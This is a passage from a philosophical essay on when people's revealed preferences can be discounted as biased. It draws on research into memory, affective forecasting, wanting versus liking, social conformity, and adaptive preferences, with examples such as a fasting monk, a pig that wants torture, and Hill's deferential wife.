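*Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak-End Rule* (Armitage, 2025) describes a trial in which Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman randomly assigned patients to an ordinary colonoscopy or a slightly longer one. In the longer version, the doctor left the tip of the instrument still for a short time at the end, which was less painful than moving it. Patients who had the longer version remembered the whole procedure as less unpleasant and were more likely to come back for another. Unlike the students, they could benefit from the extra discomfort, because repeat examinations can catch cancer early.

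Kahneman and colleagues had already recognized that this complicates consent. Few patients would agree to extra pain just to improve a memory if doctors described the two versions in advance, but most would probably ask for the longer one after going through both. We normally trust a preference more when it comes from experience, but here the experience misleads people. Armitage argues that doctors who prolong the pain without saying so fail to respect their patients' autonomy, and he notes that nobody knows whether patients would still benefit if doctors told them.

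The same difficulty affects Tomasik's suggestion that someone considering a day of torture might try some first. Ord could endure a ten-minute sample and remember its worst and last moments accurately, but he might learn little from the memory about what a whole day would add. Tomasik thinks the brain's response during an event should arguably count for more than predictions beforehand or memories afterwards.

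Researchers still disagree about how badly memory misleads people in general. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022) combined 174 results in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* and found that the peak and end of an experience were strongly related to how people later judged it (a correlation of 0.58), while its length made almost no difference. But people's average feeling during the experience predicted their later judgment about equally well. So memory may be a reasonable guide to an experience's overall intensity but a poor guide to how much of it there was. The evidence from daily life is more mixed. Scharbert and colleagues (2025) note that some studies outside the laboratory found an effect of only the peak or only the end, and that others found neither after accounting for average feeling.

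### Predicting one's own feelings

People have to predict how they will feel about experiences they haven't had yet. Psychologists have long held that these forecasts are too extreme, a tendency known as the impact bias. According to *Using emotion to guide decisions* (Carlson, Levine and colleagues, 2023), people overestimate, for example, how long they will suffer after a break-up, how happy a higher income will make them and how much they will enjoy a holiday. One explanation is that when they imagine the holiday, they picture the sunset over the beach and forget the sunburn and the wet, sandy clothes. Another is that they don't foresee how quickly they will get used to things.

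If the impact bias is strong, it could explain many preferences that seem out of proportion. A man who stays in a miserable relationship because he dreads the break-up may expect months of grief when he would grieve for only a few weeks.

Researchers disagree about how much people overestimate their future feelings. According to *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting*, Linda Levine and colleagues argue that much of the apparent error comes from how most forecasting questionnaires work. They think people can accurately predict how they will feel *about an event*, and that the exaggeration appears when researchers instead measure how people feel in general. *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* adds that some studies have found that people underestimate their future feelings or predict them accurately.

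Accuracy also depends on which aspect of a feeling people are predicting. Carlson and colleagues followed 178 medical students who were waiting to learn which hospital programme would train them. The students predicted how intensely happy they would feel one evening the following week, how often they would feel happy that day and for how much of it. They predicted intensity most accurately, and they said they had relied on intensity most when ranking the programmes. This is mildly reassuring about decisions that depend on how strong a feeling will be, but less so about a decision like Ord's, because how good ten years would be depends largely on how often he would be happy in them.

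People's everyday forecasts of their own feelings seem to be about right on average but only loosely related to how particular days turn out. In *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026) asked 209 adults each evening for a week to predict how they would feel the next day. The participants also rated their feelings nine times during each day and again in the evening. They overestimated their positive feelings by only 2 or 3 points out of 100. But when someone predicted a day 10 points better than usual for them, it tended to be only about 3 points better.

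Their results for negative feelings show that it can be unclear what a correct forecast would be. Participants predicted an average level of 29.5 out of 100, and in the evenings they also recalled an average of 29.5, but their ratings during the day averaged only 23.7. On average, their forecasts matched how they would remember the day but were too gloomy about how they would feel during it. Before calling someone's preference a forecasting error, an observer has to decide whether the forecast was supposed to match the feeling at the time or the memory of it.

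### Wanting without liking

An addict's craving may not depend on expecting pleasure. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge argues that the brain has partly separate systems for *wanting* something (feeling drawn to it) and *liking* it (enjoying it).

Some of his evidence comes from rats, which lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter. Berridge and his colleagues destroyed nearly all the dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells, in parts of some rats' brains. These rats stopped looking for food and would have starved without help, but they still licked their lips when the experimenters put sugar in their mouths. In other experiments, raising dopamine made rats work harder for sugar when they noticed a cue associated with it, although they didn't seem to like the sugar any more than before.

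Lip-licking is only indirect evidence of pleasure, since the rat might do it by reflex without feeling any. Still, the experiments show that an animal's response to a reward and its effort to get one can change separately.

Berridge and Terry Robinson used this distinction to explain addiction. On their account, repeated drug use makes the wanting system more sensitive, so the sight of a needle can trigger an intense craving in someone who no longer gets much pleasure from the drug. This kind of wanting is largely automatic. People may not notice what triggers it, and they find it hard to control. An observer who infers from an addict's behaviour that he loves the drug, or expects to enjoy it, could be wrong.

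The two systems can also differ in the other direction, when a person would enjoy something but doesn't feel motivated to do it. Some people with depression would enjoy an evening with friends but feel no desire to go. If such a person turns down the invitation, we shouldn't assume that she has weighed up the evening and prefers to be alone.

Tomasik shares the intuition that liking should take priority over wanting, since it seems absurd to give people things they want but won't enjoy. But the monk also wants something he doesn't enjoy, which is a problem for making this a general rule.

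### The fasting monk

Suppose the monk has fasted many times, so he accurately predicts how hungry he will be. A craving isn't driving his choice to fast either, since he feels drawn to bread. He has decided to accept the hunger for the sake of his calling.

The monk could still be mistaken. If he fasts only because he thinks it will bring him closer to God, his preference is derived from a belief that may be false. But an atheist who thinks that belief is false is criticising the monk's theology, and doesn't need to claim that he has overlooked or underweighted his hunger. If the monk values self-discipline for its own sake, there may be no false belief to correct.

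People accept bad feelings, or turn down good ones, for secular reasons too. Some would refuse to enter a machine that gave them a lifetime of blissful but unreal experiences. Tomasik also mentions a person who would rather stay cantankerous than become cheerful. Many ordinary choices are similar, such as sitting up all night with a sick child. If every preference that went against feeling were a bias, we would have to call the parent's choice biased.

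### Wanting to want something

One difference between the monk and a typical addict is how each regards his own motives. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt drew attention to this in a 1971 paper on free will. A first-order desire is for something like a drug or a meal. A second-order desire is about one's own desires, such as wanting to be free of a craving. Frankfurt compared three addicts with equally strong cravings:

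- The unwilling addict also wants not to take the drug, and wants this second desire to be the one that moves him. When the craving wins, he feels that it has defeated him.
- The willing addict is glad to be addicted and would try to renew the craving if it faded.
- The "wanton" has no view about which of his desires should win. He just acts on whichever is strongest.

Frankfurt was asking what makes someone a person with free will, but his distinction also suggests a test for biased preferences. We could discount a preference when the person would rather not have it, and respect it when they endorse it. The monk passes the test because he wants to be moved more by his calling than by his hunger. Tomasik guesses that most people who want things without liking them would fail the test, because they wish their cravings would go away.

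This test can explain cases that feelings alone can't. Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but causes a strong desire for another dose every morning. Going without would be painful, but the supply is unlimited, so the user satisfies the desire every day and never suffers. Most people would still rather not live that way, even though they would have many more satisfied desires.

One serious difficulty with the test is that it doesn't count the willing addict's preference as biased. Perhaps he has thought about his life and prefers it, but he may also have persuaded himself that he is happy with something he can't change.

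A more general objection is that the endorsement may itself be biased. Suppose a woman grew up in a family that regarded pleasure as a weakness, and she loves music but wishes she didn't. Under Frankfurt's test, we would discount her love of music and respect her wish to lose it, but the wish seems much more likely to be the mistake. People with anorexia may likewise endorse their refusal to eat. The philosopher Gary Watson asked why a desire should have any special authority just because it is about another desire. We could check the woman's wish by asking whether she wants to have it, but then we could ask the same about that further desire, and so on.

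The test is more useful for finding conflicts, which we can then examine by other means. The woman's wish to stop loving music might rest on the belief that pleasure makes people lazy, which someone could correct. The addict's wish to be free of his craving might be steady over many years, whether he is alone or with others, and both before and after a dose. We would then have good reason to side with his wish because it is stable, and not just because it is second-order.

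### The brain as an election

Tomasik suggests looking at smaller parts of the mind. He pictures the brain as an election in which neurons and groups of neurons vote for different actions, and the person takes the action with more votes. Suppose someone is tired but wants to reply to a comment online. If 45% of the votes are for going to sleep and 55% for replying, the person stays up, but the preference for replying is weak because it won by only 10 percentage points.

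The importance of a preference depends on how many neurons send signals and how far the signals for one option outweigh those against it. When someone puts a hand into scalding water, a huge number of neurons send strong signals, almost all of them in favor of pulling it out. Pulling the hand out therefore matters far more than replying to the comment.

It usually makes no difference whether an observer counts a person's feelings for and against an option separately, like votes, or looks only at the result. The observer could record 55 votes for and 45 against, or just a net preference of 10. But it does matter if the person's behaviour doesn't match the result.

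Tomasik illustrates this with an artificial mind. The signal from its emotional centre flips sign on the way to the part that controls motivation, so bad becomes good and the mind seeks out whatever makes it suffer. Someone who only watched its behaviour would conclude that it prefers suffering. Tomasik calls this a rigged election and says that the suffering should stop if we give most weight to what the mind actually felt.

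This mind is a working version of Armstrong and Mindermann's anti-rational tea-hater. Someone who inspected it might find the flipped sign, but that alone wouldn't show that anything was wrong. An engineer could design a healthy mind in which the emotional centre sends a positive number for harm and the next component reverses it, so that the reversal is part of the code and not a fault. To show that the mind is suffering, we would need other evidence that the original signal registers something bad, for example that it also produces dread beforehand and distressing memories afterwards.

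### The pig that wants torture

Tomasik's hardest case is an imaginary pig whose single overriding desire is for someone to torture it brutally. His description rules out the usual explanations. The pig understands what torture is like, and its desire lasts and grows stronger during the torture. It doesn't secretly enjoy the experience, because it is in agony throughout.

The pig's preference passes the tests described so far. More information won't change the pig's mind. Unlike the students with their hands in cold water, it would refuse relief if it were offered. And since the pig has only one overriding desire, it presumably has no strong wish to be rid of it, so Frankfurt's test gives us no reason to discount that desire.

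Tomasik treats the pig as another mind whose behaviour misrepresents what it feels. In a 2013 conversation that he later published, he says that preference utilitarians probably wouldn't endorse torturing it. But he says this depends on which parts of the pig's brain count as having preferences, and on the robustness of the system that wants the torture. If that system were large and deeply rooted, his method might favour torturing the pig.

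Tomasik could avoid this result by giving extra votes to the hedonic parts of the brain, and he is inclined to give them most of the weight. One good reason to do so is that someone in pain can hardly be wrong about whether it hurts, even if they are wrong about its cause or how long it will last. He also imagines a hedonistic utilitarian arguing that people aren't unified, and that we should care about the parts of a person that lose the vote as well as those that win.

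The main reason against judging people's values by their feelings is that many people, including Tomasik, don't want their feelings of pleasure and pain to override what else they care about. In the same conversation, he says that an agent who made him as happy as possible would erase his concern for suffering and fill him with drugs, and that he would rather it did what he cares about most. He also says that the suffering of distant strangers hurts him less than he thinks it should. He quotes Adam Smith's remark that a man who expected to lose his little finger tomorrow would lie awake, but would sleep soundly through the ruin of a hundred million people he had never seen. If we measured this man's values by the strength of his feelings, we would conclude that he values his finger more than a hundred million lives, and he might strongly disagree.

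Tomasik accepts that non-hedonic parts of the brain should sometimes prevail, depending on whether they seem to be "genuine members of the neural electorate" or "just voter fraud". But this leaves the original problem unsolved, because we still need a way to tell that the monk's calling is genuine and the pig's desire is not.

A prisoner who endures torture to protect her friends may be in as much pain as the pig, yet few people would call her loyalty a malfunction, so the amount of suffering can't distinguish a biased preference from a considered one. A more promising difference is that the prisoner would accept an escape that kept her friends safe, while the pig would refuse any escape because it wants the torture itself. This lets an observer treat the two differently without giving pain a fixed weight. It doesn't prove that the pig has made an error, however. That would require an argument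 that suffering isn't worth wanting for its own sake, which is a claim about value rather than about the pig's brain.

### Neural authoritarianism

Observers could abuse a method that lets them overrule people on behalf of their neurons. Tomasik calls this danger "neural authoritarianism", and it is one reason he wouldn't force the kick in the knee on someone whose neurons would accept it. He expects people's neurons and choices to match usually, and thinks observers should err on the side of freedom when they don't. Observers could still nudge people towards better choices without removing any options.

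Even accurate brain measurements can be misused, but there is also no agreed way to decide which neurons belong to the hedonic side or how strongly each one supports an outcome. Some neurons have more influence than others, and many take part in both feeling and planning. An observer who claimed to see in a monk's brain that he would really rather eat would be relying on choices about how to weight different kinds of brain activity. If those choices already favoured feelings over commitments, the observer would conclude that nearly every monk was suppressing his true preference.

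### Indifference to pain

The people described so far all had feelings that their preferences went against, but an observer would be wrong to assume that everyone who seems not to mind pain is suppressing distress. People with pain asymbolia, a rare condition that usually follows brain damage, feel pain but don't find it unpleasant. They can tell you that a pinprick hurts, and where, but it doesn't bother them.

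Suppose a woman with asymbolia lets a dentist drill her tooth without anaesthetic to save $50. Most people would have to override a strong wish for the pain to stop. She has no such wish, so in Tomasik's terms there was no vote against the drilling. Her preference could still rest on an error, because pain can signal injury and she may take that too lightly. But if she knows the drilling is safe, it is hard to see what she has got wrong.

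Pain of this kind doesn't seem very bad to Tomasik, who concludes that wanting pain to stop is an important part of what makes it bad. If no part of the pig wanted the torture to stop, its pain might be like the woman's, and the pig might not be suffering at all. For the pig to be in agony, some part of it must want the torture to end, even if that want never influences its behaviour. Adam Shriver has argued that the unpleasantness of physical pain can't be separated from the desire to avoid it in humans or rats. If he is right, a real animal in agony would always have some desire to escape, even if a stronger desire overrode it.

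We may therefore be able to distinguish someone who is suppressing distress from someone who has none. A person suppressing distress about a procedure will probably dread it beforehand, tense up during it and feel relieved when it ends. Unless they had some reason to want the pain, they would take an anaesthetic that had no downsides, whereas the woman with asymbolia might not care whether she had the anaesthetic.

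## Conformity, deference and preferences shaped by circumstances

A man at the dentist may feel pain as sharply as anyone but turn down the anaesthetic because his father is in the room and he thinks his father expects him to be brave. Tomasik lists this sort of deference to social expectations as a bias.

Other people and circumstances can affect what someone wants, or seems to want, in several ways, and not all of them are biases. Suppose a woman who has just moved to a town keeps eating at the same noodle shop:

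- She may have noticed that the locals eat there and assumed that they know where the food is good.
- She may dislike noodles but tell her colleagues that she likes them, because they do.
- She may have gone along for the company at first and then come to love noodles.
- It may be the only place she can afford, and she may have stopped thinking about the others.

If she is only pretending to like noodles, a colleague who buys them for her does her no favour. If the locals are wrong about the food, she has made an ordinary factual mistake. But if she has come to love noodles, it is hard to see what she has got wrong, even though she would never have tried them without her colleagues. It is harder to say whether she makes a mistake by settling for the place she can afford.

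### Going along with a wrong answer

*Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes an experiment in which everyone else in a group contradicts what one person can plainly see. Seven to nine male students sat together and said aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. All but one were secretly helping Asch, and in 12 of the 18 rounds they gave the same wrong answer. The remaining student heard most of their answers before giving his own.

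People who match lines like those in Asch's experiment under ordinary conditions make mistakes less than 1% of the time. The 123 students in the experiment went along with the group's wrong answers 36.8% of the time, although about a quarter never did.

Asch interviewed the students afterwards. Some of those who gave in had quickly decided that the group was right. Others didn't want to spoil his results, or thought the disagreement was a sign of some defect in themselves, which they tried to hide. Some students who held out also came to believe that the group was right, but thought they had a duty to report what they saw. So a student's answer was not a reliable sign of what the student believed.

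The group had much less influence if anyone else disagreed with it. One ally who gave correct answers cut the students' errors by about three quarters. Even a dissenter who chose a *worse* line than the group did brought the error rate down to 9%. He gave the student no reason to choose the correct line, which suggests that much of the pressure came from being the only one to disagree. But he also showed that people in the room could disagree about lines, which made the majority's answer weaker evidence.

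Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated Asch's conformity experiment at the University of Bern and analysed the answers of 202 people. When the group gave a wrong answer, unpaid participants also answered wrongly 33% of the time, compared with 25% for participants who earned one Swiss franc for each correct answer. This suggests that some of the unpaid participants could probably have answered correctly if they had more reason to. The payments were small, and nobody knows whether larger ones would have removed the effect.

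The same participants also answered five political questions aloud. On one question, 72% of participants said that trade unions should have more power when the rest of the group said so, compared with 29% when the group said they shouldn't. Across the five questions, the average gap was 38 percentage points.

The 38-point gap is between people whom the group pushed towards "yes" and people whom it pushed towards "no", and no comparison group answered the questions alone. The participants also answered in front of the group, so the gap could reflect changed opinions or just changed answers. Franzen and Mader think this result is astonishingly close to the one for lines, although the two figures measure different things.

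### Others as evidence and others as an audience

In the year Asch's article appeared, the psychologists Deutsch and Gerard distinguished two reasons for going along with a group in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*. *Informational* influence leads someone to take what others say as evidence about reality. *Normative* influence is the pull to do what others expect, for example to please them or to avoid ridicule. The newcomer who follows the locals to the noodle shop is responding to informational influence, and the man at the dentist's to normative influence.

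Deutsch and Gerard tried to separate the two with 101 students in New York. Some sat face to face with three helpers, as in Asch's experiment. Others sat behind partitions and pressed buttons, while lights showed them what the other participants had supposedly answered. In either case the others gave 24 wrong answers in all, and these are the average numbers of times that students went along with them:

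| Situation | Errors out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Face to face | 7.08 |
| Behind partitions | 5.92 |
| Behind partitions, after privately writing down their own answer and then erasing it | 3.90 |
| Behind partitions, after writing down their own answer on a signed sheet | 1.38 |
| Behind partitions, with theatre tickets for the most accurate groups | 12.47 |

Hiding the students from each other reduced the errors only a little. Deutsch and Gerard conclude that many of the remaining errors came from informational influence, since Asch's students averaged less than one error when they judged alone. But many of the students behind partitions didn't realise that the others couldn't identify their answers, so some normative influence probably remained.

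Students who were competing for theatre tickets made twice as many errors as those who weren't, even though every wrong answer made their group less likely to win. Seven of the 15 who competed said they had felt an obligation to the rest of their group, which nobody in the version without a prize mentioned. Deutsch and Gerard take this as evidence of normative influence. The students may also have trusted the others more because the prize gave everyone a reason to be accurate.

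Wanting to be right can make people more likely to follow a group. Franzen and Mader describe an experiment in which Baron and colleagues offered prize money to the most accurate eyewitnesses. The money roughly halved conformity, to 15%, when the task was easy, but increased it when the task was hard. This makes sense if people who find a task difficult treat other people's answers as useful evidence. The finding is shaky, though, because the experiment had only 90 participants split between four conditions.

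Copying people who probably know better produces a derived preference, not a biased one, and an observer can test it by correcting the belief behind it. A newcomer who chooses a noodle shop because locals eat there may well try somewhere else after learning that they go only because its owner is the mayor's brother. A crowd is also poor evidence if its members copied one another. Several students in Asch's conformity experiments suspected the others of following the first speaker like "sheep", but went along with them anyway.

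### Hiding a preference

People under normative influence may say things they don't believe. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term *preference falsification* for cases where people publicly state a preference that differs from their private one because they care what others will accept. If enough people do this, each may conclude that hardly anyone shares their real view, which psychologists call *pluralistic ignorance*. Kuran's examples include the last years of the Soviet Union, when many people opposed the regime but believed that others supported it.

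Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, found pluralistic ignorance about women's work in Saudi Arabia. They anonymously surveyed 500 married men aged 18 to 35 at a hotel in Riyadh, in groups of about 30 neighbours, and 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The men then guessed how many others in the room had agreed, with a prize for the best guess, and about three-quarters guessed too low.

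Bursztyn and colleagues showed half the men the true figure for their group. All the men then chose between a $5 gift card and signing their wives up for a service that matches women with jobs. Of the men who hadn't seen the figure, 23% signed their wives up. The share was 9 percentage points higher among those who had seen it, and the entire increase came from men who had guessed too low.

Three to five months later, the researchers telephoned the men. About 16% of the wives of men who had seen the figure had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the other wives. About 6% and 1%, respectively, had interviewed for one. The husbands reported these outcomes, and the study was too small to show whether more of the women were working.

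The men might have claimed to support women's work just to please the researchers. In a national survey of about 1,500 men, Bursztyn and colleagues checked this by giving some of them a list of policies and asking only how many they supported. Other men received the same list with women's work added. From the difference between the two averages, the researchers estimated that 80% supported women's work, without any man revealing his own view. This was almost the same as the 82% who agreed when asked directly.

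Even so, it isn't certain that the men acted on a view they had held all along. The researchers didn't ask the men's opinions again after showing them the figure, which may have changed some of their minds. Among the 65 men who had opposed women's work, those who saw the figure also seemed more likely to sign up, although the group was too small for a reliable result. They may have been persuaded, or may have stopped worrying about what the neighbours would say. Bursztyn and colleagues think most of the effect came from men worrying less about the neighbours, because most of the men had supported women's work from the start.

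A husband's preference about his wife's work may also differ from hers. In another experiment, a survey company offered about 300 women a choice between interviewing people by telephone from home and doing so in shopping malls for 20% more pay. The malls were chosen by 18% of the women who heard nothing about men's opinions. The share was 15 percentage points higher among women who were first told that 82% of young married men supported women working outside the home. If fear of disapproval had kept these women at home, their earlier choices were a poor guide to what they wanted.

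People can support women's right to work and still have doubts about its effects. A later survey of students in Riyadh, reported in *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, largely confirmed that people underestimate support for women's employment, but found a markedly different pattern in three questions about its effects on the family.

### Taking away the audience

The Saudi experiment suggests testing whether a preference remains when the audience is gone, or when the person's false belief about the audience is corrected. A doctor whose patient refuses blood in front of fellow believers could ask her again in private. The man at the dentist's could decide about the anaesthetic after his father has left the room, or after his father mentions always having one himself. If Ord still accepted the torture trade when he was sure nobody would ever learn his answer, we could rule out that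 he was trying to impress other philosophers.

It helps to ask for a person's view before they hear other people's answers. Students in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment made fewer errors after writing down their own judgement, even when they erased it before anyone else could see it. For the same reason, a committee member's vote may be more informative if she writes it down before the discussion starts.

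However, a sincere preference can also disappear when the audience does. A comedian may want to tell jokes to a full theatre but not to an empty one. The patient might accept blood if nobody would ever know, but refuse it if her congregation would find out. Accepting blood in secret and accepting it openly are different options, and she may rank them differently because she cares more about belonging to her congregation than about her health. Correcting a false belief is a safer test than removing the audience. If the patient wrongly thinks her family would never speak to her again if she accepted blood, learning the truth doesn't take away anything she values.

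An observer may also fail to remove an audience's influence, because it can persist when a person is alone. Deutsch and Gerard count a person's expectations of herself as a source of normative influence, and a woman who grew up with a strict father may still worry about his disapproval in private. People also differ in how much an audience affects them, and researchers have studied whether autistic people are less affected.

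A preference that survives the test may still have begun as conformity. The textbook chapter *Influencing and Conforming* explains that informational influence normally leads to "private acceptance", in which people really change their opinions. Tastes can also outlast the pressure that produced them. The woman at the noodle shop does like noodles if she moves to another town and cooks them alone every Friday.

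### The deferential wife

In *Servility and Self-Respect* (1973), the philosopher Thomas Hill described a wife who is devoted to serving her husband. She buys the clothes he likes, entertains the guests he chooses, and moves to another city when he finds a better job there. She seldom forms interests of her own, and when she does, she counts them as less important than his. She is happy and believes a woman's proper role is to serve her family.

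The deferential wife in Hill's example would defer even if no one were watching, because she isn't pretending. She also has a second-order desire to be a person who defers. Hill thought she was still servile because she didn't properly understand or value her own moral rights. She could reply that he has assumed a view of marriage that she rejects.

A wife who defers to her husband poses a problem for preference utilitarians, whatever their view of marriage. Suppose she wants to move to Bristol only because he does. An observer who counts both preferences in full in effect counts his twice. We could test for this by asking where she would want to move if he chose Leeds instead. If she would then want to move to Leeds, her preference for Bristol is derived from his, and she really wants him to get his way.

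That leaves the question of whether her wish to defer is her own. Andrea Westlund proposes that a person's wish to defer is her own only if she is ready to answer for it. In *Reply to Benson, Christman, Rocha, and Stoljar*, Westlund says she has never been strongly drawn to the idea that people govern themselves by following a "true" self, and that she prefers to think of owning a motive as taking responsibility for it. Jackson (2018), in *Phenomenology of Autonomy in Westlund and Wheelis*, quotes Westlund's earlier view that an autonomous person holds herself "answerable . . . to external critical perspectives".

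Suppose a friend asks the wife why her husband's job always comes first. She might say that they agreed on this while the children were small, or that her religion requires it, and then listen to the friend's objections and try to answer them. Or she might only repeat that it's what he wants, and not see why anyone would expect a further reason. Westlund's proposal gives us grounds to treat the wish to defer as her own in the first case but not the second, although she defers equally in both.

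This result will appeal to anyone who doesn't want to dismiss traditional marriages. The test doesn't require the wife to value independence or to convince her friend. It also detects something that a questionnaire about her happiness would miss.

But her answer may depend on who is asking. A shy woman might say nothing to a stranger who challenges her marriage, and a frightened one might give her husband's reasons because he is listening at the door. Someone who has heard the same sermon every week could give fluent replies without having thought about them. Basic preferences are also hard to test this way. If someone asks why you like mint ice cream, "I just do" is a good answer, and the wife might say the same about serving her husband. A supporter of Westlund could reply that she only needs to take objections seriously, not give a deeper reason. That seems right, but it makes the test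 much harder for an outsider to apply.

Other philosophers think that a readiness to answer is the wrong thing to look for. *Answerability* accepts that it may be enough to make a person morally responsible, but argues that it isn't enough for autonomy, which a person's external circumstances can also undermine. The chapter also describes a dilemma, in which denying that constrained women are autonomous seems to ignore their agency and disrespect their values, but calling them autonomous seems to overlook the constraints. *Autonomy, Self-appraisal, and the Motive of Care* goes further and argues that no procedure of rational reflection makes someone autonomous. On that account, a person's autonomy depends on whether her actions come from her deepest commitments, and a wife's devotion to her family might be one of these even if she couldn't defend it.

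*Ghost-Written Lives* (2023) places the problem in the relationship between the spouses rather than in the wife's mind. On this view, this kind of deference undermines autonomy because it lets one person rule another, which partly cuts her off from the good of writing her own life. If that is correct, something can be wrong with the marriage even when the wish to defer is entirely her own.

Westlund's test is probably most useful for finding out what a preference is based on. If the wife says that women can't manage money, or that her husband would leave if she ever disagreed with him, her friend can check whether that is true. If she gives a reason that holds up, her friend may still dislike the marriage but will find it harder to call her preference a mistake.

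### Sour grapes

In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used this fable in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to introduce adaptive preferences, which are preferences that have adjusted to a narrow or unjust set of options. The fox has a false belief about how the grapes taste, but Elster was more interested in people who stop wanting something because they can't have it and don't notice that this is why.

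Elster distinguished this kind of adaptation from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic might, and from learning. Suppose a man who loves the countryside has to move to a city and gradually comes to prefer it. If he later can move back and finds that he prefers the countryside again, his liking for the city was probably an adaptation. If he tries the countryside and still misses the city, he has probably learned something about what he likes. Offering someone the missing option is therefore a good test for adaptation when it is possible, but it may fail if the person has adapted so thoroughly that they no longer want to try that option.

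Settling for what is available is often sensible. *The Desire Machine*, a paper on desire and well-being, points out that children stop wanting to be astronauts as they grow up, and that someone choosing between a desire to visit Mars and a desire to take up woodworking seems to have reason to choose woodworking. It then describes an extreme case, a machine that performs a minor operation to make you want everything that actually happens, so you are never frustrated and never try to change anything. If well-being consists in satisfied desires, entering the machine seems to be the best thing you could do.

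The paper considers several ways to judge a change of desire, not all of which avoid this conclusion:

1. *Judge a change by the desires you have now.* The machine would then look bad, since you would stop pursuing what you currently want. But so would almost any change of desire, including giving up the wish to be an astronaut.
2. *Judge it by the desires you would have afterwards.* The machine would then look excellent.
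3. *Allow only changes that make your existing desires more coherent.* This would rule out the machine, but an adult's desires are hardly a more coherent version of what she wanted at five. It also doesn't explain why someone who had spent a whole life in the machine would be badly off.
4. *Give satisfied desires more weight the more desirable their objects are.* The machine would then do little for you, because you would want injustice and stagnation along with everything else.

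*The Desire Machine* defends the last of these. It argues that what is desirable can vary between agents, so dog food can be worth wanting for a dog but not for its owner. A differently wired agent could in principle benefit from things that do nothing for most people. But someone has to judge which things are worth wanting for that agent, and an observer who relies on what people usually want will conclude that the unusual agent wants the wrong things.

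Philosophers who work on poverty have proposed more specific standards. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum described malnourished women in a dry part of India who had no reliable clean water. They hadn't thought of their conditions as unhealthy until a government programme taught them otherwise, so their contentment had rested partly on a factual error. But Nussbaum also thought that some contented people lack things everyone is entitled to, and she listed ten central capabilities, including bodily health and control over one's surroundings. She held that if people have adapted to living without these, their satisfaction doesn't show that they lack nothing.

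Nussbaum wanted societies to guarantee the *opportunity* to have these things without forcing anyone to use it. A fasting monk can eat whenever he chooses, but a starving man can't. So we can respect the monk's preference to fast and still make sure food is available to him. This approach helps whenever the observer can add an option without taking any away, but it doesn't help a doctor who must either give blood or withhold it.

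Serene Khader's *Adaptation and Women's Empowerment* proposes a narrower test, on which a preference is inappropriately adaptive if:

- it is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing;
- it formed under conditions that don't support flourishing; and
- the person would probably change it if she examined it and lived under better conditions.

A woman who always eats last, after her husband and sons have had most of the food, may think she deserves less, or she may have decided that her sons need the food more. Khader wants aid workers to find out her reasons by talking to her, and doesn't assume that she lacks autonomy. Khader's last condition also protects unusual values better than a list alone would. A woman who kept fasting after long discussion, and when her family had plenty to eat, would probably not meet it. But when nobody can provide the better conditions, an observer has to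 predict how the woman would respond to them, and may just predict that she would come to agree with the observer.

### When satisfied people are told they have adapted

Many disabled people say that they are satisfied with their lives and wouldn't want to lose their disability. Others often dismiss this as an adaptive preference, meaning that disabled people have only learned to like what they can't change. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objects in *The Minority Body* (2016) that this reasoning is circular. To call the satisfaction adaptive, critics must already believe that being disabled is bad for people, and they can't use that belief to dismiss the evidence against it.

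Barnes argues that disability is a difference that doesn't by itself make someone worse off, although it can involve particular bad things and society often makes life harder for disabled people. Her point about evidence doesn't depend on accepting all of this. Most people would now see it as prejudice to dismiss gay people's satisfaction with their lives in the same way, by saying they have got used to not being straight.

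If the woman who eats last is anaemic and too tired to do things she wants to do, that is evidence against her arrangement that doesn't depend on disapproving of it. An observer who doubts a disabled person's satisfaction should likewise look for something specific, such as pain she plays down or an activity she gave up and still misses. It isn't enough that the observer would hate to live as she does.

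People who become disabled as adults can compare life with and without a disability from experience. Their comparison isn't decisive, since someone who has lost her hearing may have adapted to the loss. But a hearing person who can't imagine a good life without music may also have adapted to the only life she has known. If adaptation alone were a reason to discount testimony, we would have to discount the hearing person's too.

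### Does a bad origin discredit a preference?

Every preference has causes that the person didn't choose, including genes, upbringing and the wiring of the brain. People often criticise a preference by pointing to such a cause, as in "You only want children because your mother did", but the cause alone doesn't discredit the preference. Tomasik's horror of torture presumably comes partly from the evolution of animals that avoided injury. If an unchosen cause were enough to discredit Ord's willingness to accept the trade, it would also discredit Tomasik's refusal.

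A critic could say that only bad origins, such as oppression or manipulation, count against a preference. This is more plausible, but suppose two women love embroidery. One learned it because her parents kept her out of school, and the other picked it from a list of evening classes. Both now have other options and still embroider every night. The first woman's parents wronged her, but it would be odd to conclude that embroidery is therefore less good for her.

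If you discover that you believe a friend is in Paris only because a hypnotist told you so, you should stop trusting the belief, because the hypnotist's suggestion had nothing to do with where your friend is. A belief is supposed to match the facts, but it is less clear that a basic preference, such as one for mint, is supposed to match anything. Followers of Hume think it isn't, so they can use a preference's origin only as a clue to some other fault. People who believe in independent facts about value can treat a preference more like a belief, and say that oppression is unlikely to lead anyone to want what is worth wanting. But they then have to explain why evolution would be any more likely to do so.

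A bad origin does give an observer reason to look more closely. Oppression can leave people with false beliefs about their abilities or a lasting fear of punishment. Wilson (2020) argues in *Autonomy, Oppression, and Respect* that people also need self-respect to choose autonomously, which helps explain when an oppressive upbringing undermines autonomy. An observer can ask whether the first embroiderer thinks she is too stupid for anything else. If she doesn't, and nobody is pressuring her, her childhood no longer gives us much reason to doubt what she wants.

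### Changing someone's desires

Manipulation seems to be a harder case. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* adapts an example from the philosopher Richard Arneson, who imagined being happily married, devoted to his friends and attached to philosophy and mountain biking. In the adapted version, a pill would make him abandon all of this and want only to read about science. He would be happier and have more of his desires satisfied. The essay argues that if he prefers not to take the pill, taking it would be worse for him.

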